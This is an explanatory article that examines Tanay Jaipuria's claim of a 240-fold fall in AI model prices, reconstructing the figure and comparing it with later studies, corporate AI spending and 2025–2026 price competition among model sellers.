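# Tanay Jaipuria on falling AI model prices and the cost of intelligence

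## The 240-fold price fall and how it was counted

Tanay Jaipuria is a partner at the venture capital firm Wing and writes a weekly newsletter on startups, technology and business. According to Wing's profile, *Tanay Jaipuria*, he invests in AI-powered applications and in data and AI infrastructure. He was previously a product manager at Meta and a consultant at McKinsey, and he holds a computer science degree from Columbia and an MBA from Harvard. NFX's investor directory entry, *Your Intro Paths to Tanay Jaipuria*, lists three investments: MadMen AI, Billables AI and Kay.ai. Startups that build applications on AI models mostly buy access to those models, so falling prices help the kind of company Jaipuria funds.

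In autumn 2024, Jaipuria argued in *The plummeting cost of intelligence* that the cost of using AI models was falling rapidly and might approach zero for most uses. The essay opens by noting that the cost of "GPT-4 equivalent intelligence" from OpenAI had fallen 240-fold in 18 months, from $180 per million tokens to less than $1.

### How companies pay for models

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each about a short word or part of one. The venture firm a16z, which has tracked the same prices, estimates one to two tokens per word. Other companies' software usually connects to a model through an API (application programming interface), and the seller charges by the token. Sellers set one price for input, the text a customer sends, and a usually higher price for output, the text the model writes. In July 2024, for example, OpenAI's GPT-4o cost $5 per million input tokens and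 $15 per million output tokens, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils GPT-4o mini, a smaller, much cheaper multimodal AI model*.

Models have separate prices for input and output tokens, which makes comparison awkward, so analysts blend the two into one. Andrew Ng (2024), in *Falling LLM Token Prices and What They Mean for AI Companies*, assumes that 80% of tokens are input and 20% output. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens at its March 2023 release, which gives a blended price of 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 60, or $36. By August 2024 GPT-4o cost $2.50 and $10, for a blended price of $4. Ng also calculates that an assistant using 100 tokens a second costs $1.44 an hour at $4 per million. At GPT-4's original price, the same assistant would have cost about $13 an hour.

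Some developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, of their models, as Meta does with its Llama series. Any company with suitable hardware can then host such an open-weight model and sell access to it, so one model may have many sellers and prices. To find the lowest price for a given quality of answer, a study has to compare all of these prices, as well as those of companies that don't publish their models' weights.

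### Rebuilding the 240

Jaipuria took the 240-fold figure from a chart that the angel investor Elad Gil had posted on X, and he credits Gil for it. Some later profiles omit this credit. YesPress' *Tanay Jaipuria* says "he was the one who actually measured it" and dates the essay to 2023. It cannot be that old, because it covers 18 months of GPT-4 prices and GPT-4 was only nine months old at the end of 2023. Jaipuria also mentions OpenAI's "recent release of o1", a model that came out in September 2024.

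The essay does not explain how Gil counted, and $180 is not among OpenAI's launch prices for GPT-4, so the following is a reconstruction from the company's own records. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-4*, listed prices for two versions. The standard version could take in about 8,000 tokens at a time and cost $30 per million tokens of input and $60 per million of output. GPT-4-32k could take in about 32,000 and cost twice as much, $60 for input and $120 for output, which add up to $180.

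The likely candidate for the later price is GPT-4o mini, a small model released on 18 July 2024. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024) lists its prices as $0.15 and $0.60 per million tokens, or $0.75 together. Dividing the starting price of $180 by $0.75 gives exactly 240. Gil very probably arrived at the figure this way, since the starting price, the "less than $1" and the ratio all fit, but this is an inference.

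Adding the input and output prices is an odd way to measure the price. The $180 figure for GPT-4-32k covers two million tokens, one million input and one million output, so the average was $90 per million. Averaging the two prices, as a16z does in its own price series, would also give a 240-fold fall, because the sum is twice the average at both the start and the end.

The choice of models matters far more. The table shows the size of the fall for each pairing, first with input and output counted equally and then with Ng's 80/20 blend. It uses GPT-4o's price from August 2024. OpenAI had not changed its prices for standard GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini as of September 2026, according to its *Pricing* page.

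| From | To | Equal weights | 80% input, 20% output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-32k | GPT-4o mini | 240-fold | 300-fold |
| GPT-4 (8k) | GPT-4o mini | 120-fold | 150-fold |
| GPT-4-32k | GPT-4o | 14-fold | 18-fold |
| GPT-4 (8k) | GPT-4o | 7-fold | 9-fold |

The price fall calculated from the same company's prices over roughly the same period can be anywhere from 7-fold to 300-fold. Starting from standard GPT-4 instead of GPT-4-32k halves the result, and there is a case for doing so because OpenAI offered only limited access to GPT-4-32k at launch. But GPT-4o mini can take in 128,000 tokens, so the 32k version is the closer match for anyone working with long documents. Ending with GPT-4o, the larger and more capable successor, instead of GPT-4o mini divides the result by about 17.

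The same ambiguity affects a claim that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in February 2025. He wrote that the price per token had dropped about 150-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-4o (quoted in Willison, 2025). At list prices, the drop was 9-fold. The 150-fold figure fits GPT-4o mini when compared with standard GPT-4 using the 80/20 blend.

### Is GPT-4o mini as good as GPT-4?

The large figures depend on the models being "equivalent", and the evidence for that is mixed. GPT-4o mini scored 82% on MMLU, a common test of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects. The original GPT-4 scored 86%, according to data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

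OpenAI announced that GPT-4o mini outperformed GPT-4 on the LMSYS leaderboard, which ranks models by which answers people prefer in conversation. A footnote shows that the comparison was with a version of GPT-4 Turbo, a later model that ranked above the original. Epoch's table lists ratings of 1,273 for GPT-4o mini, 1,256 for GPT-4 Turbo and 1,186 for the original GPT-4. GPT-4o mini also beat GPT-4 Turbo on a set of mathematics problems, 79% to 74%. Calling it GPT-4's equal seems fair for chat and routine mathematics, but a little generous for broad knowledge.

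### Yearly rates and other measurements

These falls took different lengths of time, so comparing them requires yearly rates. If a price falls N-fold in m months, the yearly fall is N raised to the power 12/m. Jaipuria's 240-fold fall in 18 months is about 39-fold a year. Ng's 9-fold fall in 17 months is about 4.7-fold a year, which Ng expresses as a drop of 79% a year. When prices fall this fast, small changes in the dates change the yearly rate a lot. GPT-4o mini came out 16 months after GPT-4, and a 240-fold fall over 16 months is about 61-fold a year.

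Epoch AI's researchers took the score that an earlier model had reached on a test, found the cheapest models from any developer that matched or beat it at later dates, and fitted a trend through their prices. This avoided the problem of picking two models by hand. They did this for six tests, and the price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. For GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, it fell 40-fold a year, almost the same as Jaipuria's figure.

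That agreement is partly luck. In Epoch's data, the price of matching GPT-4 by the autumn of 2024 varied widely by test. GPT-4 had answered 33% of the science questions correctly at a blended price of $37.50 (Epoch gives output slightly more weight than Ng does). Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash could beat that score for $0.13, nearly 290 times less. On MMLU, though, the cheapest model in the data with GPT-4's score still cost $2.19, about 17 times less than GPT-4. The price on that test had fallen more than 200-fold only by February 2025, when Gemini 2.0 Flash reached GPT-4's score for $0.18.

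Epoch warned that the fastest drops had all occurred in the most recent year of its data and might not persist. Its table supports that caution. The 900-fold rate is for reaching GPT-4o's level on the science questions, and it is based on just four models from a seven-month period. The 9-fold rate is for reaching the level of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, and it covers a year and a half.

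Silicon Canals reports another much-quoted figure from Stanford University's *2025 AI Index Report*: the price of GPT-3.5-level performance on MMLU fell more than 280-fold, from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Silicon Canals gives the period as "about 18 months", but Epoch's release dates for the two models are 22 months apart, so the correct yearly rate is about 21-fold rather than 43-fold. Much of the fall came at the start, when GPT-3.5 Turbo brought the price down to $2 in March 2023, a tenfold drop in little more than three months. Over the following 19 months, the price fell at a rate closer to 8-fold a year.

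Neither series seems to have a newer headline number. A summary of the 2026 AI Index on DEV Community, a site where programmers publish their own articles, repeats the $20 and $0.07 figures. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* says only that prices fell at least tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, and it forecasts very cheap AI only if the trends continue.

The best later evidence points to a slower fall. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. The researchers give three reasons why their estimate is so far below Epoch's upper figures. They had almost ten times as many models per test, their data leave out the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and they measured price differently. Epoch compared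 prices per token, while Gundlach and colleagues multiplied each price by the number of tokens the model used to complete the test. This matters for reasoning models such as o1, which can have a low price per token but still cost a lot per answer because they write out long intermediate working first.

Prices still fell at different rates at different levels of difficulty. On the science questions, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold.

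Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that with quality held equal, costs fell 99.3% between early 2023 and late 2025. That is roughly 6-fold a year, well inside the range that Gundlach and colleagues found. The decline looks much slower within Du's classes of models, where prices take 1.10 years to halve in the cheapest class and 1.55 years in the middle class. Du sorts models into these classes by price, so a model that gives GPT-4's answers for a few cents counts as a cheap model rather than a cheaper GPT-4.

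### The price of a capability and the price of the best model

The 240-fold fall reported by Jaipuria, Epoch's 40-fold fall and the AI Index's 280-fold fall are all falls in a fixed-capability price, the lowest price at which any model reaches a set level of performance. This price falls mostly because new models reach the same level at a lower price. An individual model's price often stays the same for years, as GPT-4o mini's did between July 2024 and September 2026, so a customer has to switch models to benefit.

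The price of the best model on sale has fallen far less. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in March 2023, cost a blended $36 per million tokens. GPT-6 Astra, at the top of the company's price list in September 2026, cost half as much, $18. Du finds almost no steady trend in the prices of top models, and a curve of constant yearly decline accounts for only 3% of their variation. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running frontier models, the most capable at any given time, through a test rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because the newest models are larger and write more tokens per answer. A company content with GPT-4's abilities could thus see that part of its bill shrink to almost nothing, while one that always moved to the newest flagship could easily pay more per task than it did in 2023.

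## Why Jaipuria expected the cost to approach zero

Jaipuria opens the essay with the 240-fold fall in prices, then gives five reasons why they should keep falling. Three of these, competition, cheaper computation and smaller models, were already lowering prices in 2024. The other two, new architectures and models that run on the user's own device, were still mostly hopes.

### Competition among developers and hosts

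Jaipuria sees competition at two levels. Developers compete to offer models of a given quality, and by late 2024 Meta and others had open-weight models that matched GPT-4. Hosting companies then compete to sell access to the same model. His example is Llama 3.1. Meta's website listed many hosts' prices for it side by side. Customers get much the same answers from each host, so one that charges well above its costs will lose business to the others.

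Jaipuria notes that market forces alone can't keep lowering prices, because sellers also have costs to cover. Competition mainly affects how much of each saving reaches the customer. It has remained strong since he wrote, with low prices from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and price cuts in 2026. Mills (2026), in *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps*, reports that companies are using open-weight models more often, and Uber's chief technology officer cites trials of these models as one reason for the company's lower AI bills.

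Google now competes openly on price. In *I/O 2026*, its chief executive, Pichai (2026), said that Gemini 3.5 Flash cost less than half as much as comparable frontier models. He calculated that top companies, which use about a trillion tokens a day, would save over $1 billion a year by moving 80% of their work to it. That is a saving of about $3.40 per million tokens. But Gartner, a market research firm, expects AI providers to pass on only part of their savings from cheaper computing to customers, according to Fortune (2026).

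### Cheaper computation

Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that can handle many kinds of calculation. A chip designed only for inference, the work of running a trained model, can leave out circuits it doesn't need and produce more tokens for the same money and electricity. Jaipuria cites Groq, a startup that makes such chips, and Amazon's Inferentia. Amazon says its Inferentia machines handle up to 2.3 times as much work as comparable machines in its cloud, at up to 70% lower cost per inference. These are Amazon's own best-case figures, and a 70% saving is only a 3.3-fold fall in cost.

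Better software also lets existing GPUs produce more tokens. To write one token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. A server that handles many customers' requests together can read the parameters once for the whole group. Busy hosts have more requests to group, so their costs per token are lower, which is the economy of scale Jaipuria describes.

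Specialised chips have become more important since 2024. In 2026 Google split its eighth generation of AI chips into two designs for the first time, one for training and one for inference. Pichai says they deliver up to twice the performance per watt, though this is again the maker's own figure. Even so, Google expected its capital expenditure to reach $180 billion to $190 billion in 2026, about six times the $31 billion it spent in 2022.

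### Smaller models that match larger ones

A model's running cost depends heavily on its size, because each token requires calculations with most or all of its parameters. Jaipuria gives the example of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which matched the performance of Llama 2 70B despite having about a ninth of the parameters (8 billion versus 70 billion). He says the larger model was a year older, but the gap was nine months (July 2023 to April 2024).

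He credits distillation and quantization in particular. In distillation, a developer has a large model answer many questions and trains a smaller model on the answers, often for a narrow task. The licence for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model at the time, allowed developers to use the model's outputs this way if they put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name. Quantization keeps the same number of parameters but stores each one less precisely. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. The chip then has less data to read for each token, but the model is usually somewhat less accurate.

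Researchers at Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest have measured the wider trend. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai et al., 2024) defines a model's "capability density" as its effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters a standard reference model would need to get the same test scores. A 4-billion-parameter model that performs like a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

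To find the effective size, the researchers trained six small reference models with 5 million to 800 million parameters. They fitted a curve relating a model's size and amount of training data to its loss, a measure of how poorly it predicts the correct answers. Models this small score little better than chance on the tests, so the researchers used stronger open models to fit a second curve, from loss to test score. They could then work backwards from any model's test score to a loss, and from that loss to an effective size, assuming the reference model trains on a trillion tokens.

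They applied this method to 29 open models, using five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The first Llama, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while the best models of 2024 reached about 3. The highest density available doubled about every 3.3 months. The later version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (November 2025) covers 51 models and found that density doubled every 3.5 months between February 2023 and April 2025, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At this rate, density grows nearly 11-fold a year, and the model size needed for a given score would fall about 6-fold in nine months. The drop in Jaipuria's Llama example was somewhat faster than this trend.

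The study also suggests that smaller models lowered prices more than the other causes did. Xiao and colleagues found that the price of GPT-3.5-level performance fell 267-fold between December 2022 and August 2024, from $20 to $0.075 per million tokens. But $0.075 was Gemini 1.5 Flash's price for input alone. Epoch AI's blended price for that model, $0.13, gives a fall of about 150-fold, or roughly seven halvings in 20 months. At the Densing Law's rate, the necessary model size would have halved six times over the same period. Chips would account for a little less than one halving, based on the paper's figure that computing power at a given price doubles every 2.1 years. This calculation is rough because it assumes that cost is proportional to model size and ignores changes in profit margins.

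Xiao and colleagues disagree with Jaipuria about distillation. They compared several models compressed by distillation or pruning (removing less useful parts of a network) with the larger originals. Only one, Google's Gemma-2-9B, had a higher density than its original. The others were cheaper to run but had lost more ability than their smaller size would justify, possibly because their developers had not trained them for long enough. The researchers mainly attribute rising density to more and better training data. The first Llama was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and Llama 3 on 15 trillion.

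The Densing Law calls for some caution. One of the two densest models in the original study, MiniCPM-3-4B, came from the researchers' own team, and they acknowledge that some models may have seen the test questions during training. A larger exception is factual knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested it in 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found no improvement over time among models of the same size, whereas the law would have implied a gain of about 15 percentage points a year. The paper's claim that this falsifies the law seems too strong, because the original study used different tests. More likely, developers have learned to fit better reasoning into a small model but not more facts. GPT-4o mini fits this pattern, since it was stronger in mathematics than in broad knowledge.

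For most other work, Jaipuria's third cause has held up well. Pichai says Gemini 3.5 Flash, from Google's faster, cheaper line, beats the earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro on almost all benchmarks.

### New architectures

Nearly all leading language models in 2024 were transformers. When a transformer writes a token, it looks back at every earlier token, so each new token takes more work and memory as the text gets longer. A state space model condenses what it has read into a summary of fixed size and updates it with each token, so the hundred-thousandth token takes no more work or memory than the hundredth. But a fixed-size summary can lose details, such as a phone number many pages back.

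Jaipuria names Cartesia as a leading company in this field. He says that some models from the Mamba family of state space models, with only 1.5 billion to 3 billion parameters, outperformed the best transformers of the same size. He acknowledges that transformers still dominated, so state space models were a reason to expect future savings rather than an explanation of the 240-fold fall.

Developers have since used state space layers mostly in hybrid models. IBM's Granite 4.0 (October 2025) and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 (December 2025) combine many of these layers with a few attention layers, which transformers use to look back at exact details. The leading labs publish little about how they build their models, so there is no good way to tell how much the new designs have affected their prices.

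### Models on the user's device

A model that runs on a phone or laptop costs its developer nothing per token. Jaipuria concludes that for such uses the cost "will effectively drop to zero", although the user still pays for the device, memory and electricity. He cites Ollama, a program for running models such as Llama 3 8B on a laptop, and two 3-billion-parameter models Apple had announced for its own devices, one for language and one for images. In Apple's tests, people often preferred the small language model's answers to those of larger models.

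Jaipuria expected Apple to open its models to other developers, and in 2025 Apple opened its language model to them without charging per request. Xiao and colleagues give a reason to expect more of this. They estimate that, with denser models and better chips combined, the effective size of the largest model that a chip of a given price can run doubles every 88 days.

The most demanding new products run in the cloud instead of on the user's device. Gemini Spark, the personal agent that Google announced in May 2026, runs on Google's servers so that it can keep working when the user's laptop is closed. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, often using other software, and it can use far more tokens than a chatbot. If small models can't hold more facts, they will also need to look up much of what they are asked. Local models have made some simple tasks free for developers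 but have not replaced the paid services that produce the largest bills.

### Why bills rise when prices fall

Jaipuria advises founders not to worry much about inference costs, "as long as they aren't causing significant cash burn", and not to optimise too early. He suggests they think instead about which products would become possible at a tenth or a hundredth of current prices. Prices have fallen roughly as he assumed. If they fall 5-fold to 10-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the price of a given level of performance drops to a tenth in 12 to 17 months and to a hundredth in 24 to 34 months. Starting from autumn 2024 prices, it would reach a hundredth between late 2026 and autumn 2027.

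A company's bill, however, is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens. Suppose a company uses 1 billion tokens a month at $10 per million and pays $10,000. If the price falls 10-fold to $1 per million and the company's use grows 30-fold to 30 billion tokens, its monthly bill triples to $30,000. The bill falls only if use grows by a smaller factor than the price falls.

Thirty-fold growth in use is easier to reach than it may seem. Medisetty (2026), in *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale*, breaks down Uber's AI costs into users, sessions per user, turns per session, requests per turn, tokens per request and price per token. If the first five each double, total use rises 32-fold.

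Bain, a consulting firm, found a milder version of this. Token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025, but use grew by 450% as companies upgraded their AI tools, according to Fortune (2026). Using 5.5 times as many tokens at half the price makes the bill 2.75 times as large. Token costs also fell much less than the price of a fixed level of performance, as one would expect if customers kept moving to better models.

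Total use has grown quickly. Google's monthly token volume rose from about 10 trillion in April 2024 to 1.3 quadrillion, according to figures Jaipuria compiled in October 2025, and Google has since published a higher total.

| Date of figure | Tokens Google processed per month |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 9.7 trillion |
| May 2025 | about 480 trillion |
| June 2025 | over 980 trillion |
| October 2025 | over 1.3 quadrillion |
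| May 2026 | over 3.2 quadrillion |

This is a 330-fold rise in two years, though growth slowed from about 49-fold in the first year to 7-fold in the second. Use by outside developers has kept rising since, from about 19 billion tokens a minute through Google's API in May 2026 to nearly 32 billion by October, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026).

More tokens do not necessarily mean more customers or more useful answers. The Decoder argued in October 2025 that Google's token total mostly reflected computing effort. One reason is the spread of reasoning models such as Gemini Flash 2.5. The Decoder's *Google processed nearly one quadrillion tokens in June, doubling May's total* cites figures from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis showing that this model used about 17 times as many tokens as its predecessor.

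Jaipuria wrote that OpenAI's o1 might raise costs temporarily because it needed more computation per answer, but that prices should then resume their fall. The price of matching any given model did keep falling, but the extra token use was not temporary. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, explains that reasoning models perform better with more computing resources. A customer who wants the best answer therefore has a reason to spend the savings from lower prices on more reasoning. Agents also increase token use because they run a model through many steps for each task.

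### Corporate AI budgets in 2026

By May 2026, Pichai was telling developers that many companies were "already blowing through their annual token budgets". In the best-known case, Uber's chief technology officer said in April that the company had used up its AI budget for the whole year. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Uber later limited each employee to $1,500 of tokens a month. It also cites Ramp AI Index research that the heaviest users among businesses were spending around $7,500 per employee each month, and a report that one unnamed company had spent $500 million on Anthropic's Claude in one month.

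Some employers had encouraged this. Amazon ranked employees by how many tokens they used, and Meta considered AI use in performance reviews. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June, Amazon had dropped its ranking, and Meta and AT&T, like Uber, were limiting employees' use. Smaller overruns could go unnoticed. TechSpot's *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project* (2026) reports that Amazon took five months to notice the excess costs of a system for matching author information with product listings.

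Mills describes how Uber then brought its spending under control. The company sends simpler tasks to cheaper models, limits interactive sessions to 400,000 tokens and shows engineers the running cost of each session. It also extended the life of its prompt cache from five minutes to an hour. A prompt cache saves text the model has already processed, so the customer doesn't pay the full price to process it again. Engineers often left sessions idle for longer than fiveminutes, and by then the cache had expired.

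Uber's total AI spending has been stable since April, while its weekly agent requests have grown 9.4-fold since February. With the same model, the cost per 1,000 requests fell nearly 34% from its April peak. If all requests had gone to that model, stable spending would have paid for only about 1.5 times as many as in April. Most of the 9.4-fold growth must therefore have come before April or from requests to cheaper models.

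Uber's experience supports optimising costs once the bill is large, which fits the exception Jaipuria made for significant cash burn. His advice still makes sense for a startup with a small bill. If prices fall 5-fold to 10-fold a year, a startup willing to change models can get the same performance for 34% less after two to three months, without any engineering work on token use. But a startup that builds agents can run up a large bill while it still has few customers, so it may need to watch its token use from the start.

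## Price competition from DeepSeek to the 2026 cuts

A startup that waits for cheaper models is counting on sellers to keep undercutting one another. They did for much of 2025, but then several of the best-known models became more expensive, and a new round of cuts didn't begin until the summer of 2026.

### DeepSeek's prices and costs

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on many math and coding tests. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1. With the 80/20 blend of input and output tokens, R1 cost $0.88 per million tokens and o1 cost $24, about 27 times as much.

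Many people assumed that R1 had cost very little to develop, because DeepSeek had put the training cost of V3, the model underneath it, at about $5.5 million. That figure covers only the final training run, with the chips counted at a rental rate of $2 an hour. Jaipuria drew up a list of what else DeepSeek must have paid for:

| Cost | Amount | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $5.5 million | DeepSeek's |
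| Earlier experiments | $10 million to $15 million or more | Jaipuria's estimate |
| Staff | $15 million or more a year | Jaipuria's estimate |
| Outputs bought from OpenAI's models | $5 million or more | Jaipuria's guess |

Including one year of salaries, the total is at least $35 million to $40 million, about 85% of which is Jaipuria's own estimate. The last item is the least certain because it assumes that DeepSeek trained on answers from OpenAI's models. OpenAI said it had evidence of this, but DeepSeek has not published any such spending.

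The correction matters less for prices than it may seem, because a customer's payment must first cover the cost of running the model, and R1 was cheap to run. Many companies could also still afford a $40 million development bill, so Jaipuria's larger total is compatible with his expectation that competition would push prices down.

OpenAI's reasoning models became much cheaper in 2025. It launched o3, the successor to o1, in April at $10 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, then cut those prices by 80% in June, to $2 and $8. OpenAI credited more efficient software, though competition presumably affected how much of the saving it passed on.

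DeepSeek's own prices did not keep falling. In September 2026, DeepSeek charged $0.66/$1.98 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and twice that at peak hours, according to a price table in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026). The blended price was $0.92 off-peak, slightly more than R1's launch price, and $1.85 at peak, about double R1's, though V4-Pro was a much better model.

### Flagship prices rise again

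OpenAI's main model was cheapest in August 2025, when GPT-5 launched at a blended price of $3. The price then rose in several steps, though not with every new version. The table covers the flagships and some of their cheaper competitors. Each date marks a launch, a price change or a published price list.

| Date | Model | List price | Blended price |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | $0.55/$2.19 | $0.88 |
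| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | $15/$75 | $27.00 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | $1.25/$10 | $3.00 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | $1.75/$14 | $4.20 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | $2.50/$15 | $5.00 |
| May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2/$12 | $4.00 |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | $5/$25 | $9.00 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | $5/$30 | $10.00 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | $10/$50 | $18.00 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $10/$50 | $18.00 |
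| September 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, off-peak | $0.66/$1.98 | $0.92 |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4/$20 | $7.20 |
| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2/$10 | $3.60 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8/$40 | $14.40 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8/$40 | $14.40 |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | $4/$20 | $7.20 |

The sellers' pages confirm most of the important rows. OpenAI's *API Pricing* lists GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's price. Anthropic's price list includes Opus 4 and Opus 5.5, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the new price and the previous price of $10/$50. The GPT-5.2 price is from TestingCatalog (2025), a site that covers AI releases.

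OpenAI's flagship price rose sixfold in 13 months, from $3 for GPT-5 to $18 for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's top price was already $27 in 2025. It fell to $9 with a later Opus model, then doubled with Fable, a new line more capable than Opus.

The venture investor Tunguz (2026) noticed the rises in May. In *The Unsustainable Subsidy*, he found that Google, still the cheapest of the three large American sellers, had raised prices on all its models. He argues that AI companies cut prices when they have plenty of cash and want market share, and raise them when cash is tight and margins matter more.

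That explanation is plausible, but Tunguz is comparing successive models in the same product line. GPT-5.5 was better than GPT-5.4 and cost twice as much, but GPT-5.4 stayed on sale at its old price, so customers who were happy with it did not have to pay more. The price rises are a problem for Jaipuria's argument only if it covers customers who always want the best model, and he limited his claim to "most uses".

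Still, prices rose for small models too. GPT-4o mini cost a blended $0.24 in July 2024. GPT-5.4 mini, which OpenAI described as its strongest small model for coding, cost $0.75/$4.50, or $1.50 blended.

### The price war of 2026

The price rises attracted competitors. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* describes how three companies released strong, cheap models within eight days in July. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 rivalled Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on some tests. Its list price of $1.25/$4.25 is $1.85 blended, compared with $9 for Opus 4.8. SpaceX's Grok 4.5 was competitive on coding at less than half the price of Opus 4.8. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 and planned to publish its weights, although the model's 2.8 trillion parameters make it expensive for anyone to host.

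On 30 July OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest current model, by 80%. The new price was $0.20/$1.20, which implies an old price of $1/$6. *Replit taps OpenAI's low-cost Luna model for new 'Free Mode'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the cut helped persuade the coding platform Replit to use Luna for a free version of its service. In September OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-6 Luna, priced at $0.10/$0.50. In eight weeks, the blended price of the Luna line fell 11-fold, from $2.00 to $0.18.

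Anthropic made a smaller change in August, when it made the introductory $2/$10 price of Claude Sonnet 5, its mid-priced model, permanent. Existing customers' bills stayed the same, but they no longer had to plan for an increase. The price was a third lower than the $3/$15 Anthropic charged for the older Sonnet 4. Anthropic made a larger cut that autumn with Claude Haiku 5.5, which cost $0.10/$0.50 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, a tenth of the price of its predecessor, Haiku 4.5.

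These cuts look smaller over a longer period. GPT-6 Luna's $0.18 is only a quarter below what OpenAI charged for GPT-4o mini more than two years earlier. Much of the summer's fall in prices for cheaper models reversed increases from the previous months, although customers got a far better model for the money.

Prices for top-tier models were the last to fall, and they fell the least. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November at $8/$40, a fifth less than Fable 5.1. About a week later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price, also a fifth less than its predecessor. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) takes its figures from OpenAI's announcement.

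Competition was much stronger just below the top. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October at $2/$10, according to *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”*, the programmer Simon Willison's running record of model prices (Willison, 2026). Artificial Analysis scored it at 55 on its general index. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53 and cost five times as much per token. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for only seven weeks. One index is weak evidence that two models are equally useful, but a fivefold price gap gives many customers a reason to try the cheaper one.

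Some of the low prices were temporary. Google launched two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, at $2/$10, with prices scheduled to double to $4/$20 on 1 December. It also scheduled the prices of Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash to double from $0.75/$3.75 to $1.50/$7.50 on 1 January 2027. A chart that ended in November would make Google's cuts look larger than they were.

### Why the cheaper token can cost more

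List prices also say less about the cost of a job than they did in 2023, because models now differ so much in how many tokens they use. Willison reproduces Artificial Analysis's figures for what it cost to run the firm's full set of tests on each model:

| Model | List price at the time | Cost of the full test run |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | $2/$10 | $2,407 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10/$50 | $5,324 |
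| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4/$20 | $8,708 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10/$50 | $13,129 |

Claude Opus 5.5 cost 60% less per token than GPT-6 Astra but 64% more for the whole run. Fable 5.1 had the same list price as GPT-6 Astra but cost about two and a half times as much for the run. These figures are for the models' highest effort settings, where they write the most intermediate reasoning, so the gaps may be smaller in ordinary use.

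The same effect can make a price cut larger than it looks. OpenAI lowered its flagship's list price by 20% in November. But it says GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. This is OpenAI's own comparison on one test. If it holds for other work, most of the saving came from using fewer tokens or from cheaper reuse of text the model had already processed.

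### Discounts for large customers

Large customers often pay less than the list price. Sina Finance's *OpenAI降价抢单成效显著* (2026), a Chinese news item, reports that some startup founders received discounts of 20% to 30% and that OpenAI had recently offered more. The technology publication The Information reported the best-documented cases in October, and Parekh (2026) summarises its report in *AI: Anthropic’s Margin, OpenAI’s Opportunity*.

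OpenAI offered Replit more than 30% off a contract worth over $100 million a year, and Replit moved most of its AI spending from Anthropic to OpenAI. OpenAI also offered DataCamp, a training company, 40% off if it also used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, instead of Anthropic's Claude Code. A US bank doubled its number of ChatGPT accounts to 500 for the same price of about $40,000 a year. That is less than $7 per account a month, compared with a typical price of over $20.

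Anthropic also gives discounts but has been stricter about them. It ends a customer's discount once the customer reaches the spending limit in its contract, and the customer must then sign a new agreement or pay more. Anthropic refused to extend an earlier discount for Replit unless Replit committed to spending more.

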